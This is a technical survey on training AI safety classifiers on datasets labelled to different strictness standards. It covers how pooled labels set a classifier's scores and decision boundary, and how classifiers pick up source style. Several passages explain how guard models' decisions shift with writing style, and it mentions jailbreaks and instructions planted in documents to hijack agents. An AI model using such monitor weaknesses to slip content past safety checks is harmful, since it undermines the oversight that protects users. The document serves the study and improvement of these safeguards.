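# Training safety classifiers on data labelled to different standards of strictness

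## Safety classifiers, severity and labelling strictness

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, or sometimes images, as safe or unsafe. Companies run these models alongside chatbots to check users' questions and the chatbot's answers, and on social platforms to check posts. A classifier built on a language model is also called a guard model. Developers train classifiers on examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe, usually combining several datasets. The datasets often differ in how bad something must be to count as unsafe. For example, a question about how burglars choose houses may be labelled unsafe in one dataset and safe in another. A classifier trained on both receives conflicting labels for the same kind of item, often with nothing to indicate that the standard has changed.

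### From text to a decision

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guard model that Meta built on its language model Llama 2. The model's input has four parts: a list of harm categories with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The output starts with "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the text violates.

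Meta took the prompts for its training examples from data on harmlessness that the AI company Anthropic had published, and generated the responses with one of its own Llama models. Meta's in-house red team, people whose job is to attack a system in order to find its faults, then labelled them. The result was a set of 13,997 prompts and the responses to them, and three quarters of this material went into training. During training the model reads an item x and gives some probability p to the answer "unsafe". The training algorithm compares p with the label y, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and adjusts the model to shrink a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. For the choice between the two words it amounts to

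loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The penalty is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on the label in the data, and it grows without limit as the model becomes confident of the other answer. The label is the only part of the formula that reflects a judgement about harm, so the model learns to reproduce whatever standard the annotators applied.

A trained guard model produces a raw score, or logit, for each of the two words. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, turn the two logits into a probability in the usual way:

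p_unsafe(x) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)).

Logits of 1.2 for "unsafe" and 0.4 for "safe" give a probability of about 0.69 that the item is unsafe. To act on this probability, the system needs a decision cutoff t, and it treats the item as unsafe if p_unsafe(x) ≥ t. The system flags this item if t is 0.5, the value that the guard model in *Shieldstral* (2026) uses, but lets it pass if t is 0.8.

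Operators can move t after training without changing the model. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) tuned a similar threshold for the classifiers that score their chatbot benchmark. Their threshold applies to the entropy of the classifier's output, a measure of how undecided the classifier is. Moving it made the classifiers more or less conservative, trading false alarms against misses.

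### Severity and the labelling cutoff

The decision cutoff applies to the classifier's score. Annotators draw a separate line earlier, when they decide what to label unsafe in the training data. To describe that line, we first need some way to rank items by how harmful they are. Ding and colleagues use five tiers of severity in FlexBench, their benchmark for testing guard models at several levels of strictness: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. Their annotators assign an item to a tier by considering factors such as how clear the intent is, how complete the described action is, and how far the harm would reach.

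Number the tiers from 0 to 4 and write s(x) for the severity of item x. Call anything that supplies labels under one standard a source, whether it is a dataset, a group of annotators or a labelling model. Source k has a labelling cutoff θ_k, the severity at which it starts to label items unsafe:

y_k(x) = 1 (unsafe) if s(x) ≥ θ_k, and 0 (safe) otherwise.

A stricter source has a lower cutoff. The three standards in FlexBench correspond to cutoffs of 1, 2 and 3.

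| Severity tier | s(x) | Strict source, θ = 1 | Middle source, θ = 2 | Lenient source, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| Low | 1 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Moderate | 2 | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| High | 3 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Extreme | 4 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

A worried homeowner, a crime novelist or a burglar might ask, "How do burglars decide which house to break into?" The request names no target and asks for no tools. Suppose it belongs in the moderate tier, as a probing question with no clear intent, so that s(x) = 2. The strict source labels it unsafe because 2 ≥ 1, and the lenient source labels it safe because 2 < 3. Both have applied their own rule correctly. Both would label a request for a step-by-step plan to break into a particular address as unsafe, and a question about how to bake a cake as safe. They disagree only on items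 with 1 ≤ s(x) < 3, the low and moderate tiers. This range, from the strictest cutoff up to the most lenient one, is the borderline band.

Written labelling standards draw similar lines in words. Ghosh and colleagues describe a standard for chatbot answers that allows generic, high-level information of the kind a search engine would return, provided the user shows no malicious intent. It forbids help with crime that goes beyond common knowledge, which includes assembling available facts into a plan of action. A general answer to the burglary question would pass under this standard, but annotators who reject anything useful to a burglar would label it unsafe.

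Deployed systems also differ in how strict they are. The filters on Microsoft's Azure AI service use four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). By default, they filter text rated medium or higher and images rated low or higher, so the default is stricter for images. Ding and colleagues note that X permits consensually produced adult content if users label it properly, while some Reddit communities restrict sexual content and want posts fit for a general audience.

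The notation simplifies by treating s(x) as a fact about the item, although severity is a judgement. While building FlexBench, Ding and colleagues found that a language model's proposed labels matched the human ones for only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. The notation also gives each source a single cutoff, although a source may be strict about sexual content and relaxed about drugs. A separate cutoff for each category would fix this, but there would be more quantities to estimate.

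### Cutoff, definition and mistake

Sources can disagree for reasons other than strictness. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that researchers commonly divide the causes into those that lie with the annotator, with the item, and with the guidelines and setting, and treat plain errors separately. For someone training a classifier, it matters more whether two sources put different cutoffs on the same scale, define harm differently, or contain careless mistakes.

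If two sources apply different cutoffs to the same severity scale, any item severe enough for the lenient source to label unsafe is severe enough for the strict source too. They therefore disagree only on items that the strict source labels unsafe and the lenient source labels safe. This pattern follows from the definition of y_k, and it holds exactly only if neither source makes mistakes.

When datasets define harm differently, their labels usually can't be reproduced by setting different cutoffs on a single scale. A dataset about toxicity may mark an insulting joke unsafe and a polite request for a poison recipe safe, while a dataset about dangerous information does the opposite. Inan and colleagues separate the taxonomy, which lists the risks a classifier looks for, from the guidelines, which set the line between safe and unsafe for each risk. They note that two policies could have perfectly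 aligned taxonomies and still draw that line in different places.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) converts every label in its test datasets that means harmful, toxic, policy-violating or deserving of refusal into "unsafe". This makes the datasets easy to score together, but the new label doesn't show which of the four the annotators meant.

A difference in which harms two datasets cover can look like a difference in severity cutoff. Suppose one dataset covers only violence and another covers violence and fraud, with the same cutoff in both. The broad dataset marks as unsafe everything the narrow one does, so they disagree in only one direction and the narrow one looks lenient. The difference in definition becomes clear only from the items they disagree about, which here are all fraud.

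A mistake is a label that departs from the annotator's own standard. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) gives some indication of how common mistakes are. Three researchers rechecked 500 labels that expert moderators had given to comments. Between 0 and 2% of the comments the experts had flagged looked harmless on review, depending on the policy, and 8% of those they had passed looked like violations. The researchers could not settle some cases. They marked "Shoot that dirtbag horse!" as missing context because it might be a threat or a remark about a video game.

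*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a way to tell mistakes from real differences in judgement, though for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators first labelled each item and explained their label. Weeks later, they judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. A label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepts their own explanation. If the method carried over to safety data, a strict annotator would reread the burglary question and keep the "unsafe" label, while a careless one would withdraw it.

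### Why developers combine sources anyway

A single dataset rarely has enough examples of every category of harm. Of the 13,997 prompts in Meta's dataset for Llama Guard, 89 concerned suicide and self-harm and 166 concerned guns and illegal weapons. A classifier can't learn much about the finer distinctions within a category from so few examples.

In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) explain that safety labelling costs far more per example than ordinary language annotation because it needs specialised judgement, often from trained reviewers. Their model also had to handle images and 12 languages. They combined their own human-labelled examples, translated from English, with public datasets and synthetic examples of rare harms and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

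Other teams pool more data. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) began with 1,918,565 samples from six areas of safety, and Shieldstral's training set contains about 54.1 million.

Datasets pooled for training are each labelled to their own standard. Singh and colleagues say that the field has no common set of harm categories, and that a dataset made for one application may suit another badly because what counts as harmful depends on where the system is used. Liu and colleagues found that datasets differ in their label sets, in how finely they divide risks, and in the criteria annotators followed. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, also says that safety datasets and guard models follow different policies.

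It is hard to say how much disagreement this amounts to. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, merged nine datasets and had three commercial language models relabel all 32,460 items under one shared scheme. The three models' labels matched on 20,133 items and differed on the other 12,327, or 38%. That figure probably overstates differences in strictness, since a match required the exact same harm categories as well as the same safe or unsafe label. Still, it suggests that a shared written scheme won't by itself make models label items the same way.

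### Strictness by accident and on purpose

In most of these mixtures, strictness varies by accident, because a developer combined datasets that different teams had built for different purposes. Some developers, however, deliberately use differences in strictness.

One purpose of using different labelling standards is to find borderline cases. The Qwen team trained strict and loose versions of a classifier and marked items as "controversial" when the versions' predictions conflicted.

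Another approach is to recover severity from binary labels. Suppose three sources have cutoffs of 1, 2 and 3. An item that only the first labels unsafe must have severity 1, and an item that only the first two label unsafe must have severity 2. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) does something similar with real classifiers, sorting items into five ordered levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core", based on the pattern of agreement among three guard models and an existing binary label. The inference is less certain there because one of the models reads only text while the other two also take the image, so a split vote may reflect missing information as easily as a difference in strictness.

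A developer may also want one model to apply several policies. Shieldstral's training examples include an instruction on how strict to be: strict for jailbreak attempts, moderate for general safety and hate speech, and lenient for data on response quality. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), this helps the company combine sources that would otherwise be incompatible. Because the strictness level varies with the subject matter, it is difficult to tell how much the stated strictness contributes on its own.

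Both kinds of mixture raise the same practical questions. What score will a pooled classifier, trained on the combined labels without information about their sources, give the burglary question? Does the score change if an item's format or topic reveals its source? When can developers treat a difference in strictness as label noise, meaning labels that differ from what the target standard would give, and use statistical methods for noise? Can they estimate how strict each source is, and should they then relabel the data or give the classifier the applicable standard as an input? If the finished classifier outputs a probability of 0.7, which standard does that probability refer to?

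A clean test of these questions would label the same items at several cutoffs, mix the labels in known proportions and train a classifier on each mixture. No published experiment seems to vary strictness alone in this way, so much of what follows rests on derivation and on evidence from related problems such as hate-speech detection. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) comes fairly close, training each image classifier at one of five policy levels and testing it at all five. A model that learned from level-one labels by ordinary supervised training called every image safe and scored 0% at the other four levels, and training at level five caused severe losses at levels one and two. However, each classifier learned from a single standard, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of mixing them.

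## What a classifier learns when it cannot tell the sources apart

Suppose a developer merges several labelled datasets, shuffles the examples and drops the column that records each one's source. Standard fine-tuning has much the same effect. *REALM* (2026) describes it as ignoring who supplied a label and treating every label as equally reliable. The pooled classifier is therefore trained on one version of the burglary question marked unsafe and a near-copy marked safe, and it has to give both a score.

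### The score as a share of the labels

Let π_k be source k's share of the training data, so that the shares add up to 1. Assume that every source collects the same kinds of items, so that π_k is the same for a cake recipe as for a threat. (If an item's format or topic gave its source away, the shares would vary from item to item.) Now pick a training example with text x at random. It comes from source k with probability π_k, and source k labels it unsafe exactly when s(x) ≥ θ_k. The chance that its label is "unsafe" is therefore

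P(unsafe | x) = Σ_k π_k · 1[s(x) ≥ θ_k],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To work it out, add up the shares of all the sources strict enough to reject the item.

Training pushes the classifier's score towards this number. Write η for P(unsafe | x). If the model gives such items the probability p, its average cross-entropy loss on them is

L(p) = −[η log p + (1 − η) log(1 − p)],

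and the slope of L is (p − η) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below η and positive when p is above it, so the loss has a single lowest point, at p = η.

A classifier can learn the fraction of labels marked unsafe even when each item has only one label, because a network gives similar texts similar scores. If a hundred variants of the burglary question each have one label from one source, training moves their scores toward roughly the same value, the fraction marked unsafe. For items with several labels, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that training on one label drawn at random from the annotators' votes has the same expected loss as training on the "soft label", the full distribution of votes.

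### Three sources in one model

In this example, three sources supply 40%, 35% and 25% of the training data and start to label items unsafe at low, moderate and high severity, respectively. The table gives the probability of an unsafe label that the pooled classifier should learn for each severity tier, and what a deployed system would do at three decision cutoffs.

| Severity | Sources that label it unsafe | Learned probability | Decision at 0.3 | Decision at 0.5 | Decision at 0.9 |
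|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | none | 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| Low | strict | 0.40 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Moderate | strict and middle | 0.75 | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| High | all three | 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Extreme | all three | 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

The burglary question is in the moderate tier, so training moves its score towards 0.75. A more confident model would do worse on the training data, because the average loss on such questions is 0.56 at a score of 0.75 but 1.16 at 0.99 (using natural logarithms).

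The 0.75 is the fraction of the training data that came from sources which would reject the question, not a measure of how harmful the question is. If the developer includes the lenient dataset twice, the burglary question's score drops from 0.75 to 0.60 and the score for low-severity items drops from 0.40 to 0.32, even though no labels have changed. The spacing of the scores is also arbitrary. High and extreme items get the same score because no source labels them differently.

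People have read scores from Perspective API, a widely used classifier, as the share of people who would find a comment toxic. Google's Jigsaw unit has run this free toxicity scorer since 2017 and will close it at the end of 2026. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a comment that six of ten raters called toxic got a training label of 0.6. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes an output of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, and that the resulting scores match neither severity nor agreement among annotators. So a classifier trained on the share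 of raters who called each comment toxic doesn't necessarily output the share of people who would, even if the raters were representative.

### Why a cutoff of 0.5 gives the weighted median

At severity s, the learned probability is the combined share of training examples from sources whose labelling cutoff is s or lower. It reaches 0.5 at the weighted median of the labelling cutoffs, which is the cutoff of the source that first brings the total to half or more when shares are added from strictest to most lenient. In the example, the total is 40% after the strict source and 75% after the middle one, so a decision cutoff of 0.5 reproduces the middle source's standard and flags everything from moderate upwards.

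If the strict source's share rises to 55% and the others fall to 25% and 20%, low-severity items score 0.55 and the system starts flagging them. The average labelling cutoff falls only slightly, from 1.85 to 1.65, but the boundary drops a whole tier. At a strict share of 45% or 49%, the boundary would not have moved. The average can also change without moving the boundary. If the lenient source in the original mixture is replaced with one that rejects only extreme items, the average rises to 2.10 while the boundary stays at moderate.

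A developer who adds a strict dataset and sees no change in the flagged items can't conclude that the next strict dataset will be harmless, because the total share of strict data may be just short of half.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved a more general theorem that fits this result. If labels flip with a probability that varies between items but stays below one half for every item, the best possible classifier at a cutoff of 0.5 is the same as it would be with clean labels. If we treat the moderate standard as clean, then in the 40/35/25 mixture the strict source flips 40% of the labels on low items and the lenient source flips 25% of those on moderate items, so both rates are under half. At a strict share of 55%, the condition fails for low items, which is where the boundary moved. The theorem's guarantee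 holds only at a cutoff of 0.5. For any other cutoff t, the paper shows that the right comparison point shifts by f(x)(1 − 2t), where f(x) is the item's flip rate, so an operator would have to know the flip rates to place it.

### Several standards from one score

The disagreement between the sources also lets an operator choose among the three standards after training by moving the decision cutoff, because low, moderate and high items receive different scores. As the table shows, a cutoff of 0.3 gives the strict standard, 0.5 the moderate one and 0.9 the lenient one.

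Any cutoff above 0 and up to 0.40 would reproduce the strict standard, any above 0.40 and up to 0.75 the moderate one, and any higher cutoff the lenient one. The range of cutoffs for each source is as wide as that source's share of the data. A source that supplies 2% of the examples has a range only 0.02 wide, so small errors in the scores would obscure its standard. No cutoff can produce a standard that no source applied, such as one that rejects extreme items and allows high ones.

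The scores don't have to match the shares exactly. If training stretches or squeezes the scores but keeps the items in the right order, the tiers remain separable, and the operator can find the gaps between them with a modest number of items labelled under the standard they want. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) uses a similar idea to estimate the best performance that any model could reach on a task. It starts from probabilities that an unknown order-preserving transformation has distorted, and approximately recovers the originals by fitting a rising curve to yes-or-no labels.

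The strict source labels every item of low harm or above "unsafe", so a classifier trained only on that source should give them all a probability near 1. Moving the decision cutoff from 0.3 to 0.9 therefore doesn't change how it classifies them. A real network's outputs will still differ slightly, perhaps 0.97 for one item and 0.99 for another, but the labels don't train it to score the more harmful item higher.

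*BingoGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard model and a test set with four levels of severity for unsafe responses, checks this on real models. Both Llama Guard 3, a successor to Meta's early guard model, and BingoGuard itself gave an average probability of "unsafe" above 0.9 at all four levels. Llama Guard 3's average did not rise steadily with severity. Its scores still had some use as a ranking, since it put the responses in the wrong order for 56 of 279 prompts with several responses each. The scores seem to reflect severity to some extent, perhaps because of the underlying language model, but the differences fall within a narrow band near 1.

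Ding and colleagues separated the effect of the score's form from the effect of the information in the labels. They trained versions of one model on different targets and tested each at three levels of strictness, using F1, which combines the fraction of flags that are correct with the fraction of unsafe items caught. With yes-or-no labels and a decision cutoff tuned for each level, the average F1 on prompts was 64.3. They then converted the same labels into numbers from 0 to 100, drawing mostly high numbers for unsafe items and mostly low ones for safe items. The average was 64.6, so a finer scale gained almost nothing when the labels contained no extra information. The average rose to 77.9 when the numbers instead came from a language model that graded severity against a written rubric, and the researchers adjusted them to agree with the original labels.

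The training data came from two public datasets, so this isn't a clean test of a single source. If the two differed in strictness, the difference was too small, or too confounded with other differences, to make the three levels recoverable.

### When annotators are inconsistent

Real annotators don't apply cutoffs perfectly, although the analysis so far assumes they do. For BingoGuard's test set, at least three people graded each of 200 sample responses under the same written guidelines. Their agreement was 0.53 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and 0.67 on ordinal Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises near misses less than large ones. The higher alpha is consistent with people mostly confusing neighbouring levels.

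To allow for this, replace the hard step with a smooth curve:

P(unsafe | x) = Σ_k π_k · σ(a(s(x) − θ_k)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The number a measures how consistently a source applies its cutoff. When a is very large the curve is almost a step, and when a is small the source often labels items contrary to its own cutoff, most often those close to it. A source labels an item exactly at its cutoff "unsafe" half the time, so to keep the example comparable the cutoffs have to move to the gaps between the tiers, at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The pooled probabilities are then as follows.

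| Severity | Perfectly consistent | Fairly consistent, a = 4 | Inconsistent, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Low | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| High | 1 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Extreme | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

When annotators are fairly consistent, all three decision cutoffs still work. When they are inconsistent, cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.5 still give the strict and moderate standards, but 0.9 misses high-severity items, and the lenient standard requires a cutoff of 0.7 instead. An operator could find this cutoff by testing candidates on labelled items, but would get the wrong cutoff by calculating it from the sources' shares of the data.

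As a shrinks, each source's curve becomes nearly straight, and the severity at which the pooled score crosses 0.5 moves from the weighted median of the cutoffs toward their weighted average. The sudden jump in the boundary also becomes more gradual. At a = 1, raising the strict share to 55% raises the pooled score for low-severity items only to 0.47, so the boundary stays at moderate.

Inconsistency is useful in one way. Because the smooth curve keeps rising with severity, even a single strict source's labels now carry some information about severity. At a = 1, that source would label 62% of low items, 82% of moderate items and 92% of high items unsafe, and a decision cutoff of 0.7 on the resulting classifier would give the moderate standard. The earlier conclusion about a single strict source therefore depends on annotators being consistent. The differences between these percentages shrink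 as annotators become more consistent, and they are smallest among the more severe items. At a = 4, the same source labels 99.8% of moderate items and 99.995% of high items unsafe. To get the lenient standard, an operator would have to set the cutoff between those two numbers, which leaves almost no room for error in the scores.

### How close trained networks come

The derivation describes the best possible function of the text, fitted to unlimited data. A learning algorithm can get close to that function in a simple simulation. Menon and colleagues drew 5,000 points from two overlapping clusters and flipped labels more often near the true boundary, much as uncertain annotators would. An algorithm that fits a linear score and a rising curve to convert it to a probability closely estimated the probabilities of the noisy labels. With a cutoff of 0.5, its predictions matched the clean labels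 on 99.5% of new points.

Neural networks can also come close to the human vote distribution if they see enough votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human judgements each. They trained one network on the full distribution of votes and another on a single label per image, drawn afresh from the votes on each pass through the data. Measured against the human distribution on held-out images, their losses were 0.510 and 0.505, not a significant difference. A network trained on majority votes had a loss of 0.728. When they shuffled the vote distributions between images, accuracy fell to 12%, so the networks had learned which images divide people rather than a general level of doubt.

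Tracking human disagreement in text looks harder. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on fixed representations from larger models, using either soft labels or majority votes. Across three datasets, soft labels reduced the distance between the predictions and the annotators' votes by 32% on average. But on a language task with 100 annotators per item, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' was only 0.28 with soft labels, compared with 0.13 with majority votes.

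Even a classifier that learned the mixture perfectly would have low accuracy on borderline items. If 40% of the labels on low-severity items are "unsafe", a classifier that calls them all safe disagrees with 40% of the labels, and no other answer does better. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports what looks like this pattern in HateXplain, a collection of posts whose annotators highlighted the words behind their labels. Neither soft labels nor a separate output for each annotator improved accuracy on posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, but calibration did improve. Of the pairs of annotators who labelled such a post differently, 73% had highlighted substantially the same words, so they seem to have noticed the same thing but applied different standards.

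A model with too little capacity to tell low from moderate severity has to give both the same score, and the best single score is the average across all the items. If the two tiers are equally common in the data, that average is 0.575, and a decision cutoff of 0.5 flags both. If low items are three times as common, it is 0.49, and the system passes both. The boundary then depends on how many items of each kind the developer happened to collect. In *Distributional Generalization*, for example, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled 30% of the cats in an image training set as objects. A simple fully connected network couldn't distinguish cats from dogs even with correct labels, so it could not confine the effect of the relabelling to cats.

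If the expected share of "unsafe" labels is 40% but there are only 20 borderline, low-severity examples of some kind of harm, there is roughly a one in four chance that ten or more of them are labelled "unsafe". The model would then learn a score of 0.5 or higher and flag the whole group.

Training sets may well contain few examples in this region. *BingoGuard* defines four severity levels and suggests that the training data for WildGuard, another guard model, falls mostly into the upper two. WildGuard's results on FlexBench would be consistent with this. Half of that benchmark is benign and the other half is split evenly across four tiers, so a system that flagged everything would get an F1 of 66.67 under the strict standard, 54.55 under the moderate one and 40 under the lenient one. On chatbot responses, with a cutoff tuned for each standard, WildGuard scored 66.67, 54.55 and 74.61. It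 could identify severe responses, but for the two stricter standards, tuning apparently produced no cutoff better than one that flagged everything.

Pooled safety data usually gives each item one label that stays fixed throughout training. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested a milder version of this by keeping each image's label for 5, 10 or 50 passes instead of drawing a new one on every pass. The loss against the human distribution rose from 0.503 with a new label on every pass to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. The expected target was the same in every case, but keeping labels for longer gave the network more time to memorise individual annotators' opinions.

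Nakkiran and Bansal trained a larger network on the relabelled cats until it had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones. On new images, it labelled roughly 30% of cats as objects but seldom did so with other animals. In a related experiment, they varied the fraction of one class that was mislabelled from zero to one. The network's error rate rose almost in step with that fraction, whereas an ideal classifier would ignore the wrong labels until they passed one half and then switch to them completely.

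If safety classifiers behave the same way, a pooled classifier that has memorised the 40/35/25 mixture will confidently flag about 40% of low-severity items and confidently pass the rest, rather than giving each one a score of 0.40. Which items it flags will depend on which training examples they resemble. The overall flag rate would then rise gradually with the strict source's share, with no jump at one half, and moving the decision cutoff would recover very little.

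Stopping training early brought the network closer to the ideal classifier, and so did taking a majority vote among several separately trained networks. Guard models are often trained only briefly. BingoGuard was trained for two passes through its data, which leaves much less room for memorisation than the 200 passes in the experiment with human votes. Its scores still averaged above 0.9 for every level of unsafe response, so a short training run doesn't by itself produce well-separated steps.

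## Whether a classifier can infer each source's standard

Datasets usually differ in format, topic and tone as well as in strictness. One may consist of casual forum posts and another of polished requests to a chatbot. These differences remain in the text even if a developer drops the column that records each item's source. A classifier trained on the pooled data can therefore reduce its loss by applying to each borderline item the standard of the dataset it resembles.

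### When the shares vary from item to item

Let π_k(x) = P(source k | x) be the probability that a training item with text x came from source k. This probability replaces the fixed share π_k in the mixture formula. The score is still the combined share of the sources strict enough to reject the item, but the shares now depend on the item's text.

Suppose two sources each supply half the data. The strict source labels everything of low severity or above unsafe, and the lenient source labels only items of high severity or above unsafe. "Do burglars avoid houses with dogs?" is a low-severity question. If 90% of the training items similar to this question came from the strict source, the classifier should give it a score of 0.9. It should give an equally mild question a score of 0.1 if only 10% of the items similar to that question came from the strict source.

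| Severity | Looks 90% like the strict source | Looks 50% like it | Looks 10% like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Moderate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| High | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The earlier question about how burglars choose a house is in the moderate tier, but it scores only 0.1 when written in the lenient source's style. That is far below the score for the mild question about dogs when written in the strict source's style. With a cutoff of 0.5, the system flags the mild question and passes the more severe one. The average score on low-severity items is still 0.5, so checking averages would not reveal the problem.

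In this example, an operator can recover the strict standard with a cutoff of 0.05 or the lenient one with a cutoff of 0.95. The cutoffs must move closer to 0 and 1 as style becomes a better guide to the source. If style identified the source with certainty, low-severity items in the lenient style would score 0, the same as harmless text such as a cake recipe, so no cutoff could separate the two as the strict standard requires.

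Intermediate standards are easier to lose. For example, a middle source might flag items of moderate severity or above. Forum-style items could come 80% from the strict source, 10% from the middle one and 10% from the lenient one, while chatbot-style items come 10%, 10% and 80% from those sources. Low and moderate items would then score 0.8 and 0.9 in forum style, but 0.1 and 0.2 in chatbot style. To apply the middle standard, a system would have to flag moderate chatbot-style items at 0.2 and pass low forum-style items at 0.8, which a single cutoff can't do. A separate cutoff for each style would work if the operator knows which styles matter.

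Training rewards this behaviour. Without a source cue, the best score for a borderline item in the two-source example is 0.5, which gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, the loss falls to 0.33. The cue does not change the loss on clearly safe or clearly unsafe items, where the sources agree.

A small dataset can also dominate the scores of text that resembles it. By Bayes' rule, π_k(x) is proportional to π_k · q_k(x), where q_k(x) is how common text like x is within source k. Suppose a dataset makes up 2% of the training data, and 49% of its items use a format that only 1% of the other items use. Half of the training items in that format then come from the small dataset, so its labelling cutoff influences their scores as much as the cutoffs of all the other sources combined.

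After deployment, a user's message comes from none of the training datasets. The classifier still scores it by its resemblance to those datasets, so two users who ask for the same thing in different styles may get different decisions.

### Recognising, applying and carrying over a standard

To produce these scores, a classifier must recognise the source and apply that source's cutoff. It might also be able to apply the standard to content the source never covered, or describe the standard in words. Each ability needs separate evidence, because a classifier can have one without the others.

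A network may contain information about an item's source that has no effect on its output. It may also use the source without having learned a cutoff. Suppose nearly all the forum posts in the training data are unsafe. A classifier that judges severity imperfectly will learn to raise the score of anything that looks like a forum post, including a cake recipe. If it had instead learned the forum's stricter cutoff, forum style would raise the scores of items of low or moderate severity, but not the score of the recipe.

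A classifier that applies the strict cutoff to forum-style questions about burglary may have learned to do so only for burglary. Showing that it had learned a general standard would require it to be equally strict about forum-style questions on another topic, such as drugs, when none of the forum posts in its training data mentioned that topic.

### How well classifiers recognise datasets

There is strong evidence that models can recognise which dataset an example came from, and the earliest of it comes from images. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a model to play "Name That Dataset", which meant identifying the collection a single image came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger and more varied collections. A network trained on a million images from each of three collections identified the source of new images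 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 62% on all 20 combinations of three collections tested, and a network with only about 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%.

Liu and He also split a single collection at random into pretend datasets. A network could learn to tell these apart only by memorising individual images, which became impractical as they added more images. Networks that can tell real datasets apart must therefore be picking up on consistent differences between them.

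The differences between collections need not be in what the images show. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) traced much of the networks' accuracy in identifying an image's collection to its original resolution, because resizing images to the same dimensions leaves faint marks that depend on that resolution. They gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures at a resolution common in one collection, and the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to that collection. When they grouped real images by content without using the collection names, the groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time.

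Despite that last result, the content does carry information about the source. A simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 66.9%, so the features differ between collections, though not enough to form the main groups. For a pooled safety classifier, it hardly matters whether a cue is superficial or meaningful, since either kind can reveal a source's labelling standard equally well.

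Models can also tell text datasets apart. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, compared collections of web pages that different teams had filtered from the same public archive. A small language model identified which of three collections a passage came from 74.8% of the time. When choosing between two of them, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 63% for two machine learning researchers who had studied examples. A classifier may therefore be able to distinguish sources in pooled data that look the same to a developer.

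Conversations with chatbots are closer to what guard models classify. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) removed obvious markers, such as placeholders for names, from seven conversation datasets. Using only the users' messages, a classifier identified the correct dataset 53.3% of the time, against 14.3% by chance. It correctly identified 86% of the conversations from HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers to train models to be helpful and harmless.

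Some of this could reflect differences in what people talk about in each dataset. To check, Suh and Chang selected subsets of three datasets with the same mix of topics, purposes, follow-up behaviour and lengths. Accuracy on pairs of datasets fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 74.9% and 83.2%. Balancing topics across sources therefore won't hide where an item came from.

Guard models that judge replies have even more information about which dataset a conversation came from. In one comparison of three datasets, showing a classifier the chatbot's replies raised its accuracy at identifying the source from 72.5% to 94.2%, probably because each dataset contains replies from particular chatbots. The classifier also needed little training data, reaching 65.3% with 400 conversations from each dataset and the replies hidden.

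### Signs that safety classifiers use these cues

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from safety data. The study pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, some benign and others containing harmful requests, jailbreaks or instructions planted in emails and documents to hijack an AI agent. Fomin ran the prompts through a language model and trained simple classifiers on its activations (the numbers it computes internally). One classifier predicted which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. The language model had not been trained on this task, so a developer who builds a guard model on it starts with a network that already represents the source.

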